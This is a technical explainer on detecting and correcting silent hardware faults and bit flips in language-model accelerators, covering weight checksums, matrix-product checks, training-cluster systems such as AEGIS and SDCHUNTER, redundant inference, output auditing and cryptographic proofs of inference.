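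When a checksum doesn't match, the server should stop sending answers and reload the weights from a clean copy. That copy sits on a disk or in memory that can also fail, so the server has to verify it against the signed hash before loading it. Only the answers sent since the last successful check are suspect, about a minute of answers if the server checks every minute, and the operator can regenerate them or warn the users.

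If the server can copy 25 GB per second, reloading 70 GB takes about three seconds. Checksums for small groups of weights make this much faster, because the server only has to replace the groups that don't match.

RADAR sets every weight in a damaged group to zero instead of reloading the group, which works fairly well when there are few bit flips. Ten chosen flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing the damaged groups of 512 weights brought it back to about 61%. With many flips, zeroing can do more harm than the flips themselves. When Liu and Chen randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of four language models, the unprotected models collapsed in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials, while the models with RADAR collapsed in all of them because it had zeroed so many groups.

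A server can also reconstruct a damaged weight from stored results, as LM-Fix does. Suppose a row of weights is 3, 5 and 2, and the test input is 1, 4 and 2. The stored result is 3 × 1 + 5 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 27. If the 5 has turned into 13, the result is 59, which is 32 too high. Dividing 32 by the input of 4 shows the weight is 8 too high, so the correct value is 5. Repairing several damaged weights takes several test inputs. LM-Fix can repair up to 50 weights per layer, uses 1.9% to 5% extra memory and is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. Repair is most useful on a small device without a fast local copy of the model.

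Investigators may also want to know exactly which bits changed. *BitFlipScope (2025)* describes a method that can locate the individual damaged bits if a clean copy of the model is available for comparison. Without a clean copy, the method can only narrow the damage to a large block of the model.

Reloading the weights doesn't fix whatever changed them. If the same place fails again, the memory is probably defective or an attack is still going on, and the operator should take the GPU out of service.

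### Models that tolerate flips

Developers can also make a model less sensitive to flipped bits. Guo and colleagues cite a training method that raised the number of targeted bit flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 from about 28 to at least 500. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) presents a method that roughly doubled the number of flips attackers needed to lower accuracy by 10%, given the same number of NeuroPots decoys. Both methods are expensive to use on a large language model because they require training.

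Liu and Chen's *Rotated Robustness* requires no training. It builds on the fact that a flip does more harm if the damaged weight multiplies a large input. If a weight changes by Δw and its input is x, the result changes by x × Δw. In one layer of the small language model OPT-125M, most inputs were between −0.2 and 0.2, but one reached about 6, so the same flip changed the result at least 30 times as much for that input as for most others. Liu and Chen examined three single flips that each ruined a different model, and all three had hit weights that multiply unusually large inputs.

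Their method spreads these large inputs over many positions. If X stands for the inputs, W for the weights and Q for a rotation, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The two rotations cancel out, so the result stays the same apart from rounding. For example, inputs of 6 and 0 with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 give a result of 3. Rotation turns the inputs into 4.24 and 4.24, and the weights into about 0.424 and 0.283, which again give 3. An error of 1 in either rotated weight changes the result by 4.24, whereas before rotation the same error changed it by 6 in the first weight and had no effect in the second. When the rotation spreads an input of 6 over 512 positions, each carries only about 0.27.

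The operator rotates the weights once, before deployment, and the GPU rotates the inputs every time. To save work, the method spreads the largest inputs more widely than ordinary ones.

Liu and Chen tested eight language models by flipping up to 100 bits that a search had picked to do the most harm. Without protection, all eight collapsed after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, two small models lasted for 79 and 99 flips, and the other six survived all 100. Random flips caused no collapse in 1,000 trials on each of four models, which suggests a true collapse rate below about 0.3%. On the H200, rotation increased prompt processing time by 5% to 14% and the time per new token by 0.5% to 10%.

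Recreating the three ruinous single flips in the rotated models took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. An attacker who looked for different weak points might not need thousands, since the two small models collapsed after fewer than 100.

Much of the benefit seems to come from rotation in general. QuaRot, an existing rotation method for compressing models, protected five of the eight models just as well, though it slowed prompt processing more. Operators who use such a method may already have some of this protection.

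Rotation protects only the eight-bit weights in a model's linear layers, which hold most of its weights. It does not protect the word embeddings, the normalization settings or the scale factors that convert compressed weights back to their normal range. Liu and Chen tested for general collapse, not for backdoors or single false answers. The operator still needs checksums to detect flips, because a model that tolerates them shows no sign that they have happened.

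### Faults that leave the checksum unchanged

A model can give a wrong answer even when all its weights are correct. Most of ByteDance's defective GPUs made arithmetic errors, which a checksum of the weights would not have detected. A checksum can't verify the key-value cache either, because the cache changes with every token and has no fixed reference. A test text like LM-Fix's may expose an arithmetic fault, but only if the fault occurs during the test. Checks on the matrix products themselves are better suited to arithmetic errors.

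A brief error can also disappear before the next check. If a damaged value stays in the on-chip cache for three seconds and the server checks once a minute, there is only about a 5% chance that a check runs while the value is there. Even then, the check may miss the error if it reads the correct value from main memory instead of the cache.

A compromised chip is even harder to catch, because it may be running the check itself. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan swaps weights inside the accelerator, so a checksum of the memory would still match. A malicious chip could also report the expected checksum without calculating it. Calculating the checksum on the server's CPU helps only if the GPU sends the CPU the weights it actually uses. Comparing the model's answers with those from another chip doesn't depend on what the suspect chip reports about its memory.

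## Checking the arithmetic while the model runs

Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and a program can check the results for arithmetic errors without repeating the multiplication. Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) traces it to a 1984 paper by Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham.

### Adding up the rows

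Suppose the GPU multiplies a matrix A, which holds the values for the current tokens, by a matrix B, which holds weights. The check relies on this identity:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

The 1 stands for a column of ones, and multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. The program can multiply A by B and add up each row of the product, or it can add up each row of B and multiply A by those sums. In exact arithmetic, both give the same numbers.

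Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty circuit turns the 50 into 58, the second row of the product adds up to 101 instead of 93, so the program can detect an error of 8 in that row.

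*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains that the program can find the wrong entry by repeating the check with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in place of the ones. In the example, the damaged row gives 43 + 2 × 58 = 159 instead of 143. The difference of 16 is twice the error of 8, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it. This works only if the row contains a single error.

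Checking the product of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 67 million additions and multiplications, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 137 billion needed to repeat the calculation. The saving in time is smaller, partly because the chip also has to read the matrices for the check. On a Huawei AI chip, Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 12% with checksums and more than 200% with duplicate calculations.

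The simple check misses errors that cancel out. If the 43 became 35 while the 50 became 58, the row would still add up to 93. The check also misses a damaged weight if the program calculates the row sums of B from the damaged matrix, because both routes then use the same wrong number. But the weights of a finished model shouldn't change, so a server could calculate their row sums once from a clean copy and store them. A later change to a weight would then cause a mismatch if it was large enough.

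Freivalds' method can catch errors that cancel out in a simple checksum. To check a matrix product AB, it replaces the checksum's column of ones with a column r of random numbers and compares (AB)r with A(Br). *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) lists it among the methods that need only about n² operations for n × n matrices, whereas ordinary multiplication needs about n³.

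In the simplest version, each random number is 0 or 1, so the example has four possible columns. The columns (0, 0) and (1, 1) miss the two cancelling errors, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) reveal them. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes a round at most half the time, whatever the errors are, so 20 independent rounds miss fewer than one wrong product in a million. For the large matrices above, 20 rounds take less than 2% as many operations as the multiplication.

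### When rounding looks like a fault

Chips round their results, and the bfloat16 number format rounds very coarsely. Between 256 and 512, it can store only even numbers. If a row of the product contains 4,096 numbers near 300, the chip rounds each by up to 1. Most of these rounding errors cancel, but they typically leave the row sum off by about 37, so an error of 30 in one entry is hard to tell from ordinary rounding.

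The program therefore has to tolerate some mismatch. The classic formula for the tolerance is valid only if

K × u ≤ 0.01

where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding step of the number format. With 4,096 products, K × u is about 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16, so the formula doesn't apply.

Ma and colleagues had this problem when they tried the check on their 15 faulty servers. It raised false alarms on healthy servers in bfloat16, and in float32 it regularly flagged only one of the faulty ones. This is a poor result, but it may not be due to the method alone, because the servers may have made different errors in float32 and the extra work may again have made errors rarer. Some errors may also have been too small to exceed the tolerance, or have occurred outside the matrix multiplications.

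Khosla used about 80 million row comparisons on an NVIDIA T4 to set the tolerance so that a healthy chip should raise a false alarm in about one multiplication in a million. He then flipped single bits in the bfloat16 results.

| Flipped bit | Share caught |
|---|---|
| One of the four highest exponent bits | 83% |
| One of the four lowest exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign bit | 78% |
| One of the four highest fraction bits | 5% |
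| One of the three lowest fraction bits | 0% |

The check caught 76% of the exponent flips, well short of the 90% target Khosla set before the experiment. This is a little better than it looks, because larger errors are easier to detect, so the missed flips were mostly those that changed the computed result least. Gao and colleagues caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits, but with different chips, data and tolerances.

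Khosla also describes two mistakes that are easy to make. An early version of the program added all the row sums into one total, which hid every sign and fraction flip in 1,800 tests. The analysis also missed some of the worst errors because they produced mismatches that were no longer finite numbers, and comparing these with the tolerance returned false.

A program can avoid much of the rounding problem by adding up the rows before the GPU rounds its results. The GPU's Tensor Cores multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the running sums in float32, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. According to Gao and colleagues, summing before that last step makes it possible to detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. Lei and colleagues injected errors as large as the usual float32 mismatch. Sums taken before rounding revealed 98% of them, while sums taken after rounding revealed none and needed errors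 roughly 10,000 times larger to do as well.

Operators often can't add a check at that point, because the multiplication programs come from the GPU's maker and are closed. Napolean and colleagues therefore have the maker's program output the float32 result, which they check before rounding. Moving the unrounded numbers, which take up more memory, adds about 11% to the time of a multiplication with 4,096 products per sum. The check itself also adds substantial time, taking 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds, compared with 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds for the multiplications. When the researchers flipped 2,048 bits in the results of one type of layer in Llama-2-7B, the method undid more than 99% of the damage to the model's predictions.

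Adding integers avoids the problem because it involves no rounding. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) uses this in a check for language models compressed to integers. The check is meant to detect errors and correct them exactly.

### AEGIS: a quick check, then a replay

AEGIS, the system that found 18 incidents in ByteDance's training jobs, runs quick checks during training and tests any suspicion later. Lei and colleagues built three kinds of check into it.

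For matrix multiplications, AEGIS compares row sums, taken before the final rounding. For attention, it uses the fact that each token spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it looks at. If P holds these attention weights, the backward pass of training calculates

dV = PᵀdO

where dO is the gradient that enters this step and dV is the one that leaves it. Because each row of P adds up to 1, the columns of dV must have the same sums as the columns of dO. An error in an earlier part of the attention calculation can also show up here, since the rows of P may then no longer add up to 1.

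The remaining check adds very little work because it uses calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs discard many intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. AEGIS condenses both versions into short fingerprints that must match exactly, so the check doesn't have to allow for rounding differences. It also covers operations other than matrix multiplication.

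When a row sum looks wrong, AEGIS saves the row of A with the largest mismatch and the matching row of the result. It doesn't need to save the weights because they are already in the GPU's memory. GPUs in a large job often wait for data from one another, and AEGIS uses these pauses to repeat the suspicious calculation. It also reserves a little time at the end of each training step for any calculations it hasn't yet repeated. If the new result differs from the saved one by even one bit, AEGIS reports an error, and the operator can remove the machine and restart from a checkpoint.

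With the replay, a false suspicion causes only a little idle time, so AEGIS can use a fairly tight tolerance. It raises the tolerance after a suspicious result, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a period without suspicious results.

Running all the checks slowed training by an average of 1.6% to 2.4%, depending on how many types of multiplication AEGIS covered. In production, checking only a sample of the multiplications reduced the overhead to 0.86%. The fingerprints detected 12 of the 18 incidents, and the sums and related warnings detected the other six.

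Lei and colleagues also ran a training job ten times on each of the eight faulty machines, only two of which the vendor's diagnostics had found. AEGIS detected errors on all eight, though no single check caught all eight. It had apparently already caught at least some of these machines, so the test is weak evidence of how well it detects new kinds of fault. The only faulty GPU it is known to have missed in production made its errors outside the model's main layers.

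There were few false alarms. One mismatch came from a bug in the training software. AEGIS also issues unconfirmed warnings when one GPU's mismatch is far larger than those of other GPUs doing the same operation. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from the suspect GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce offline. Three of the other four were probably false, since they came from different GPUs early in training, when a model's values are still unusual.

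Replaying a computation on the same chip can miss a permanent fault, because the fault may produce exactly the same wrong result twice. Napolean and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method. AEGIS probably shares it, since its replay relies on weights in the GPU's own memory. All the faults that Lei and colleagues observed came and went, but AEGIS would have had trouble confirming permanent ones.

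### SDCHUNTER: two copies of the same job

SDCHUNTER, ByteDance's other system, compares GPUs with each other. It starts when engineers notice a symptom, such as a spike in the loss or an unexplained crash. Zheng and colleagues designed it to get the training job running again before finding the exact GPU at fault.

A large training job contains many groups of GPUs, each with a copy of the model. SDCHUNTER splits these groups into two halves, called replicas, and gives both the same data from the last checkpoint. Within each group, different GPUs handle successive stages of the model, and SDCHUNTER hashes the results that each stage passes to the next. Healthy replicas produce identical hashes, so a mismatch points to a particular part of the cluster. If it isn't clear which replica is wrong, running a third on spare machines can show which one is.

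The operator removes the suspicious group and resumes training on the rest. This first phase repeats fewer than 100 training steps, and the job is running again within an hour.

SDCHUNTER then replays the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, and compares the intermediate results layer by layer. It traces the first difference to the GPU that calculated that result. This takes less than another hour and doesn't delay the training job.

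The two phases save time because checking the output of every operation would have made the job take nearly eight times as long, while the hashes between stages added less than 4% to the running time. Slower replays also make the operator wait longer for a rare error to recur.

SDCHUNTER, which handled 40 incidents in production, found every GPU in a set confirmed to be faulty, but such a set can't include GPUs whose faults every method missed. When the researchers injected errors, it found 91% of them.

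SDCHUNTER runs only after a symptom appears, so it would probably not have run for most of the incidents that AEGIS found, since only three of them caused visible failures. But it can catch a GPU that makes the same mistake every time, as long as the GPU it is compared with doesn't make it too. An operator of a large cluster therefore has good reason to use both.

### Why healthy runs must match exactly

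Both systems need deterministic execution, meaning the same calculation on healthy hardware always gives the same bits. GPUs don't guarantee this by default, because they may add numbers in a different order each time. For example, in bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, since the format can't store 257, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two ones first gives 258. Without a fixed order, AEGIS's replay could report an error on a healthy GPU, and SDCHUNTER's hashes would differ all the time.

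Zheng and colleagues fixed the random seeds and the order of additions, and turned off the software that picks the fastest program for each operation. They also had to keep the way the GPUs communicate constant, because a broken network card can otherwise change the order in which the cluster adds up its results. Moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did, so SDCHUNTER replays the original job instead of a smaller test version.

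Deterministic training seems worth the extra effort even without hardware faults. It barely slowed training, and it cut debugging time by 70% because engineers could also reproduce software problems exactly.

### Checks on a model in use

AEGIS can't move from training to inference unchanged. Inference has no backward pass, so the chip doesn't calculate the same results twice, and AEGIS can't use the fingerprint comparison that found two-thirds of the incidents. The row sums still work, but the server has less time to confirm a suspected error before the user sees the answer.

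Huang and colleagues give further reasons why checking every multiplication is difficult. A running language model already spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and their version of the check needs more memory accesses. Programmers would also have to add the check to many different GPU programs. Storing the row sums of the weights should reduce the memory problem, because the GPU wouldn't have to reread the full weight matrix for the check.

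One solution is to protect only the layers where errors do the most damage, mainly those that condense many values into fewer. In tests on three models, this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected errors while covering about 31% of the multiplication work. The 31% is a share of operations, so the actual slowdown could be different.

The key-value cache needs its own check. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes a checksum that the server can verify before reusing a finished block of the cache. In April 2026, the researchers offered it to the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The maintainers declined because they didn't consider the bit-flip attack plausible in current deployments.

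In that study, the server ran without deterministic execution, so when it recalculated a damaged block, the result could differ slightly from the original. Tests on 210 runs without injected errors confirmed that ordinary rounding was the cause. An exact comparison would have treated such a block as faulty.

### A chip that checks itself

These checks are much weaker against a malicious chip than against a defective one because, as with checksums of the weights, the suspect chip usually runs the check itself. A defective GPU is unlikely to make an error in the multiplication and a matching error in the check, but a hardware trojan could be designed to produce both. SDCHUNTER compares several GPUs, but each GPU calculates its own hashes, and the method assumes that at least one replica is healthy. That assumption is reasonable for rare, independent defects, but not if every GPU of that type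 contains the same trojan.

Freivalds' check could help if a separate, trusted processor ran it. The processor would get A and B from a trusted source, receive the product from the GPU, and only then generate the random numbers. The GPU couldn't prepare errors that cancel out, because it would have to return the product before the numbers existed.

Moving the data would take most of the time. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product takes up 67 MB in float32, so sending it to the server's CPU at 25 GB per second takes 2.7 milliseconds. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second finishes the multiplication in about 0.34 milliseconds, so the CPU could check only a sample. Checking a random 1% of the multiplications would give it a 95% chance of catching a chip that falsified 300 of them, but only a 1% chance of catching one that falsified a single multiplication at the decisive moment.

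Rounding also gives a malicious chip some room to alter results, because the CPU has to accept small differences. Möller and colleagues showed that such differences can determine the answer of a model that someone has prepared for the purpose. The CPU can check only what the GPU sends it. Napolean and colleagues point out that modern attention programs never store one of their main matrix products, so no outside check can verify it afterwards.

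## Running the model more than once and comparing

An operator can also send the same request to a second accelerator and compare the two answers. This method, called redundant inference, doesn't rely on anything the suspect chip calculates about itself. It covers the whole model, including the parts that a row sum or a checksum of the weights leaves out. However, it requires extra runs, and two healthy GPUs often give different answers.

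### Two copies, three copies and lockstep

If two copies of a model disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so the system can only stop or run the request again. With three copies, it can keep the answer that at least two give.

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 answers, and errors in different copies are independent. Then

both of two copies wrong = p² = 1 in 100 million

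at least two of three copies wrong = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 in 100 million

Three copies do slightly worse by this measure because any of three pairs can fail, but they can keep working after a single error. Both figures are upper limits on the wrong answers that get through, since the wrong copies also have to agree with each other. Wrong copies always agree on a yes-or-no decision, but two independent errors in a long text will hardly ever produce the same wrong text.

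A chatbot can usually run two copies of the model and add a third only when the first two disagree. With these numbers that happens for about 0.02% of requests, so the average is 2.0002 runs per answer instead of three. A system that can't tolerate an occasional delay needs to run all three from the start.

Lockstep processors make the comparison in hardware. *Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (2021) describes the common form, in which two processors run the same code at the same moment or one or two clock ticks apart. In a looser form, each processor has its own clock and memory, and the system compares only their results. Lockstep chips are popular in cars, and *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) lists commercial two-core chips from Arm and three-core chips from Infineon.

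Large computing chips generally don't have a second full GPU for comparison, according to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023). The operator can run the same program on separate GPUs or on different parts of one GPU. Using different parts of one GPU would probably catch a fault in a single execution unit, like the one Lei and colleagues traced, but not a damaged weight that both parts read from the same memory.

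### When copies fail together

The estimate of 3 in 100 million is far too optimistic if the copies can fail for the same reason. If 5% of errors have a common cause that affects every copy, such common-cause failures occur with probability

0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 in a million

This is about 170 times the figure for independent errors. Two more copies would reduce the independent part to about 1 in 100 billion but leave the shared part at 5 in a million. The 5% is only an example, but with three copies, the shared part is smaller than the independent part only if fewer than 0.03% of errors have a common cause.

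Copies of a model usually have a lot in common, such as the weight file, software, power supply and type of chip. *SafeLS* (2023) explains that two processors in the same electrical state can make identical errors, which a comparison can't detect. Safety standards therefore require designers to prevent common-cause failures. The usual method is diverse redundancy, which makes the copies differ so that the same disturbance causes different errors. A simple example is a short delay between two lockstep cores.

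Running the model twice on the same GPU is the easiest way to give both runs a common cause of error. Say that 1 GPU in 1,000 is defective and gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the others make no errors. The average error rate is 1 in 10,000. Two runs on the same randomly chosen GPU are both wrong with probability 0.001 × 0.1², or 1 in 100,000. If the operator picks a GPU separately for each run, the probability is 1 in 100 million.

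### Auditing a random sample

Duplicating every answer is expensive, so an operator may prefer to rerun a random sample later on trusted hardware. If the auditor reruns a share a of all answers, and m answers are wrong, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − a)^m

As with spot checks of a GPU's multiplications, an audit of 1% of answers has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 wrong answers but will almost always miss a single one. It is therefore a way to find a GPU that keeps making errors. Even then, a GPU that gets one answer in 10,000 wrong would answer about 3 million requests before the audit had a 95% chance of catching an error, and users would already have received the wrong answers.

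The formula also assumes that nobody times the corruption to avoid the audits. The auditor should choose which requests to check only after the server has sent and recorded its answers, because a compromised system could otherwise behave well for those requests. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and asks for evidence about the answers afterwards.

Auditing an answer takes less computing than producing it. The text already exists, so the auditor can run all of it through the model at once, as in prefill, instead of generating it token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second. Leaving aside the prompt, which takes the same work both times, auditing 1% of answers would add 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing. Auditing every answer would add 20% to 33%, which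 might be acceptable for important decisions.

A failed audit doesn't identify the cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention an evaluation of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference in how they used tools. Wrong settings or software bugs could explain such a gap at least as well as faulty chips.

### Why healthy GPUs write different text

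Healthy hardware often gives different answers to the same prompt, which complicates all these comparisons. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the token with the highest score.

The cause is again the order in which the GPU adds and rounds numbers. This order can differ between two identical requests because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size determines the shape of the matrices, and for a different shape the software may use a different multiplication program or split the sums differently. This changes the last digits of the token scores. If the top two tokens have almost the same score, their ranking may change, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

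The company Thinking Machines found that these differences arise mainly because the server's load, and therefore the batch size, changes (quoted in Willison, 2025). CPUs and TPUs have the same problem.

Cankaya (2026) tested this in more detail in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The number of other requests in the batch could change the computed values behind an answer, but the content of those requests never did. During prefill, batch size stopped mattering once the text was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Results matched to the last bit, even on different cards, when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs were the same. The only randomness came from certain programs for integer-compressed models, because they add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

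A different type of chip gives different numbers even if everything else is the same. The Tensor Cores of an A100 add eight bfloat16 products to the running total in one step, and other generations can group the products differently. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials and square roots in different ways. Answers can also change with the number of GPUs that share the model, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* notes.

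An operator who compared only the text of repeated runs would find far more harmless differences than real errors. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated GPU runs differed from the first run in at least one token. At that rate, if one answer in 10,000 is really wrong, the operator would get about 2,000 false alarms for every real error.

### Making the runs match

One remedy is to use multiplication programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted them. Cankaya says one set of these programs reduces speed by about 20%, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own. Neither set makes different chips produce identical results. *BlockLock* (2026), which gets identical results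 by fixing the shape of the batch, also treats each GPU generation as a separate case.

Cankaya suggests leaving the server's programs unchanged and recording the batch size, which means storing one extra whole number per pass through the model. The auditor then repeats the calculation with a batch of the same size. Since the content of the other requests doesn't matter, dummy text should work. This method adds almost no work for the server and eliminates rounding differences, so any mismatch needs an explanation. But the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software, sometimes even the same library version.

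Agreement between chip types is harder to achieve. An earlier method, LayerCast, calculates in 32-bit precision, which usually makes the differences between chips too small to change a token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which instead keeps the order of additions fixed. In every test, its linear layers gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

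### Comparing within a tolerance

If exact agreement isn't possible, the auditor can compare numbers from inside the model and accept small differences. In Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025), the server stores the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor reruns the text and checks whether the values match within set limits. The method made no errors in the paper's tests, which included different types of GPU.

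Karvonen and colleagues found two weaknesses in TOPLOC. It uses the same limits for every model, which makes it poor at detecting small changes, such as more strongly compressed weights. Also, a matching record shows that the model processed the text, but not that it would have generated it, so a server could run any text through the model and get a perfect record. For the same reason, TOPLOC could miss a chip fault that affects only the final step of choosing the token.

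Their own method, Token-DiFR, includes that step. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the server and the auditor agree on a seed that gives both of them the same random numbers. For each token, the auditor then calculates

gap = (s_A + T × g_A) − (s_B + T × g_B)

Here A is the token the auditor's run would choose, and B is the token the server sent. For each token, s is its score and g is its random number. T is the temperature, which sets how much chance matters. If A and B are the same token, the gap is zero. If the two totals are 14.20 and 14.18, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 5 would be much more suspicious.

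More than 98% of tokens matched on healthy hardware. At 98%, a 300-token answer would contain about six harmless mismatches, so the auditor has to average the gaps over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to recognise a model with weights compressed to four bits. Smaller changes, such as storing the key-value cache with less precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The server does no extra work beyond using the agreed seed.

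The test closest to a hardware fault was a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose among the few highest-scoring candidates with equal probability. Token-DiFR detected it in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the version that chose between the top two tokens when the healthy runs came from both A100 and H200 GPUs, because those runs already differed considerably. Giving more weight to rare large gaps made the bug detectable, as did using the same type of GPU for both sides. Real faults may affect far fewer than 1% of tokens, so the method is probably better at finding a GPU that errs often than at catching one wrong word.

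A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values on the server with the auditor's. The server condenses thousands of values into a few by multiplying them by a random matrix that the auditor also knows, and the auditor measures how far the results are from its own. Two tokens were enough to detect compression to four bits. In the hardest test, with an A100 server and an H200 auditor, the method needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32 for similar accuracy. But operators have to modify their server software to use Activation-DiFR, and like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the server chose the tokens.

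### Identical or different chips

Comparing runs on identical chips is the most sensitive test, because it reveals even a wrong last digit. It works well for faults like those at ByteDance, which affected individual GPUs, since a healthy card of the same type would have given the right result. It doesn't help against a design error or a trojan that every card contains. If a picture contains the trojan's trigger, all three copies give the same wrong answer.

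Chips from different makers share fewer weaknesses, but their numerical results differ, so the auditor has to allow a tolerance within which small errors can go undetected. The chips may also use the same weights and inputs. If switching to different makers cut the share of common-cause errors from 5% to 0.5%, shared failures would occur 5 times in 10 million, which is still 17 times the rate for independent failures. A mismatch may also come from a manipulated model, like those of Möller and colleagues, rather than a faulty chip.

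Integer arithmetic avoids this choice, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results from a language model on ARM and x86-64 processors, and from integer matrix multiplication on a CPU and a GPU. In a test with an image model, the integer version marked exactly the same pixels as the ordinary version. But the operator has to serve the integer version of the model.

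One chip can also imitate another. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100 and H100, bit for bit. Its output matched the GPU output for single blocks of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and for one full pass through the model. An auditor could use it to check an A100 exactly without owning one. A CPU is much slower than a GPU at this work, so the method is best for small samples. Part of the program consists of measurements from NVIDIA's chips, so it would copy a design error that affected those measurements, but not a trojan that was dormant when they were taken.

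*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* suggests adding a small, less precise accelerator alongside the large one for checks that must keep up with the main chip. The smaller accelerator can detect only large deviations, but these are often the ones that matter for object recognition.

Most operators should probably start by comparing answers from identical GPUs, because defects in individual chips are the problem operators are known to have. Rerunning a small random sample of queries on different hardware then gives some protection against faults that all their GPUs share.

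### Proofs that replace the second run

An auditor needs a model's weights to rerun it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that when a company keeps its weights secret, its customers don't have them, and don't know the hidden instructions or the random seed either. A cryptographic proof would let these customers check an answer anyway. The company first publishes a commitment, a value calculated from the weights that ties the company to one particular model. It then sends a proof with each answer, and the customer can check the proof on an ordinary CPU. A valid proof for a wrong answer is practically impossible to make, so the customer doesn't have to trust the chip that produced the answer or the proof.

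Many such systems use a method called sumcheck, in which random numbers save the customer most of the work, as in Freivalds' check. For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy gives four results, 1, 1, 3 and 6. The company claims that they add up to 11, and sends the customer the formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is 2 + 7x. The customer sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.

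The customer now picks a random x, say 4, for which 2 + 7x is 30. The company has to send g(4, y), which is 9 + 12y. For y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 9 and 21, which add up to 30 as they should. The customer then picks a random y, say 5, and calculates both 9 + 12 × 5 and g(4, 5). Both are 69, so the customer accepts the total.

To defend a false total, the company would have to send a wrong formula at some point. Each formula describes a straight line, and two different lines meet at one point at most, so the wrong formula can match the right one for no more than one random number. Real systems draw that number from a large range, about 2^124 values in the newest one, so the company has almost no chance of cheating by luck. With 30 variables, the customer needs 30 short steps instead of adding up a billion results.

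Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system for open models. The figures for FlashProve come mostly from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

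| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion weights in use per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Proving time compared with inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one CPU core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
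| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The proving times aren't directly comparable, because Solberg measured Sable against its own integer software and Anthropic measured FlashProve against a standard server with eight H100s. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the single most likely next token after a given text, while a Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random choices.

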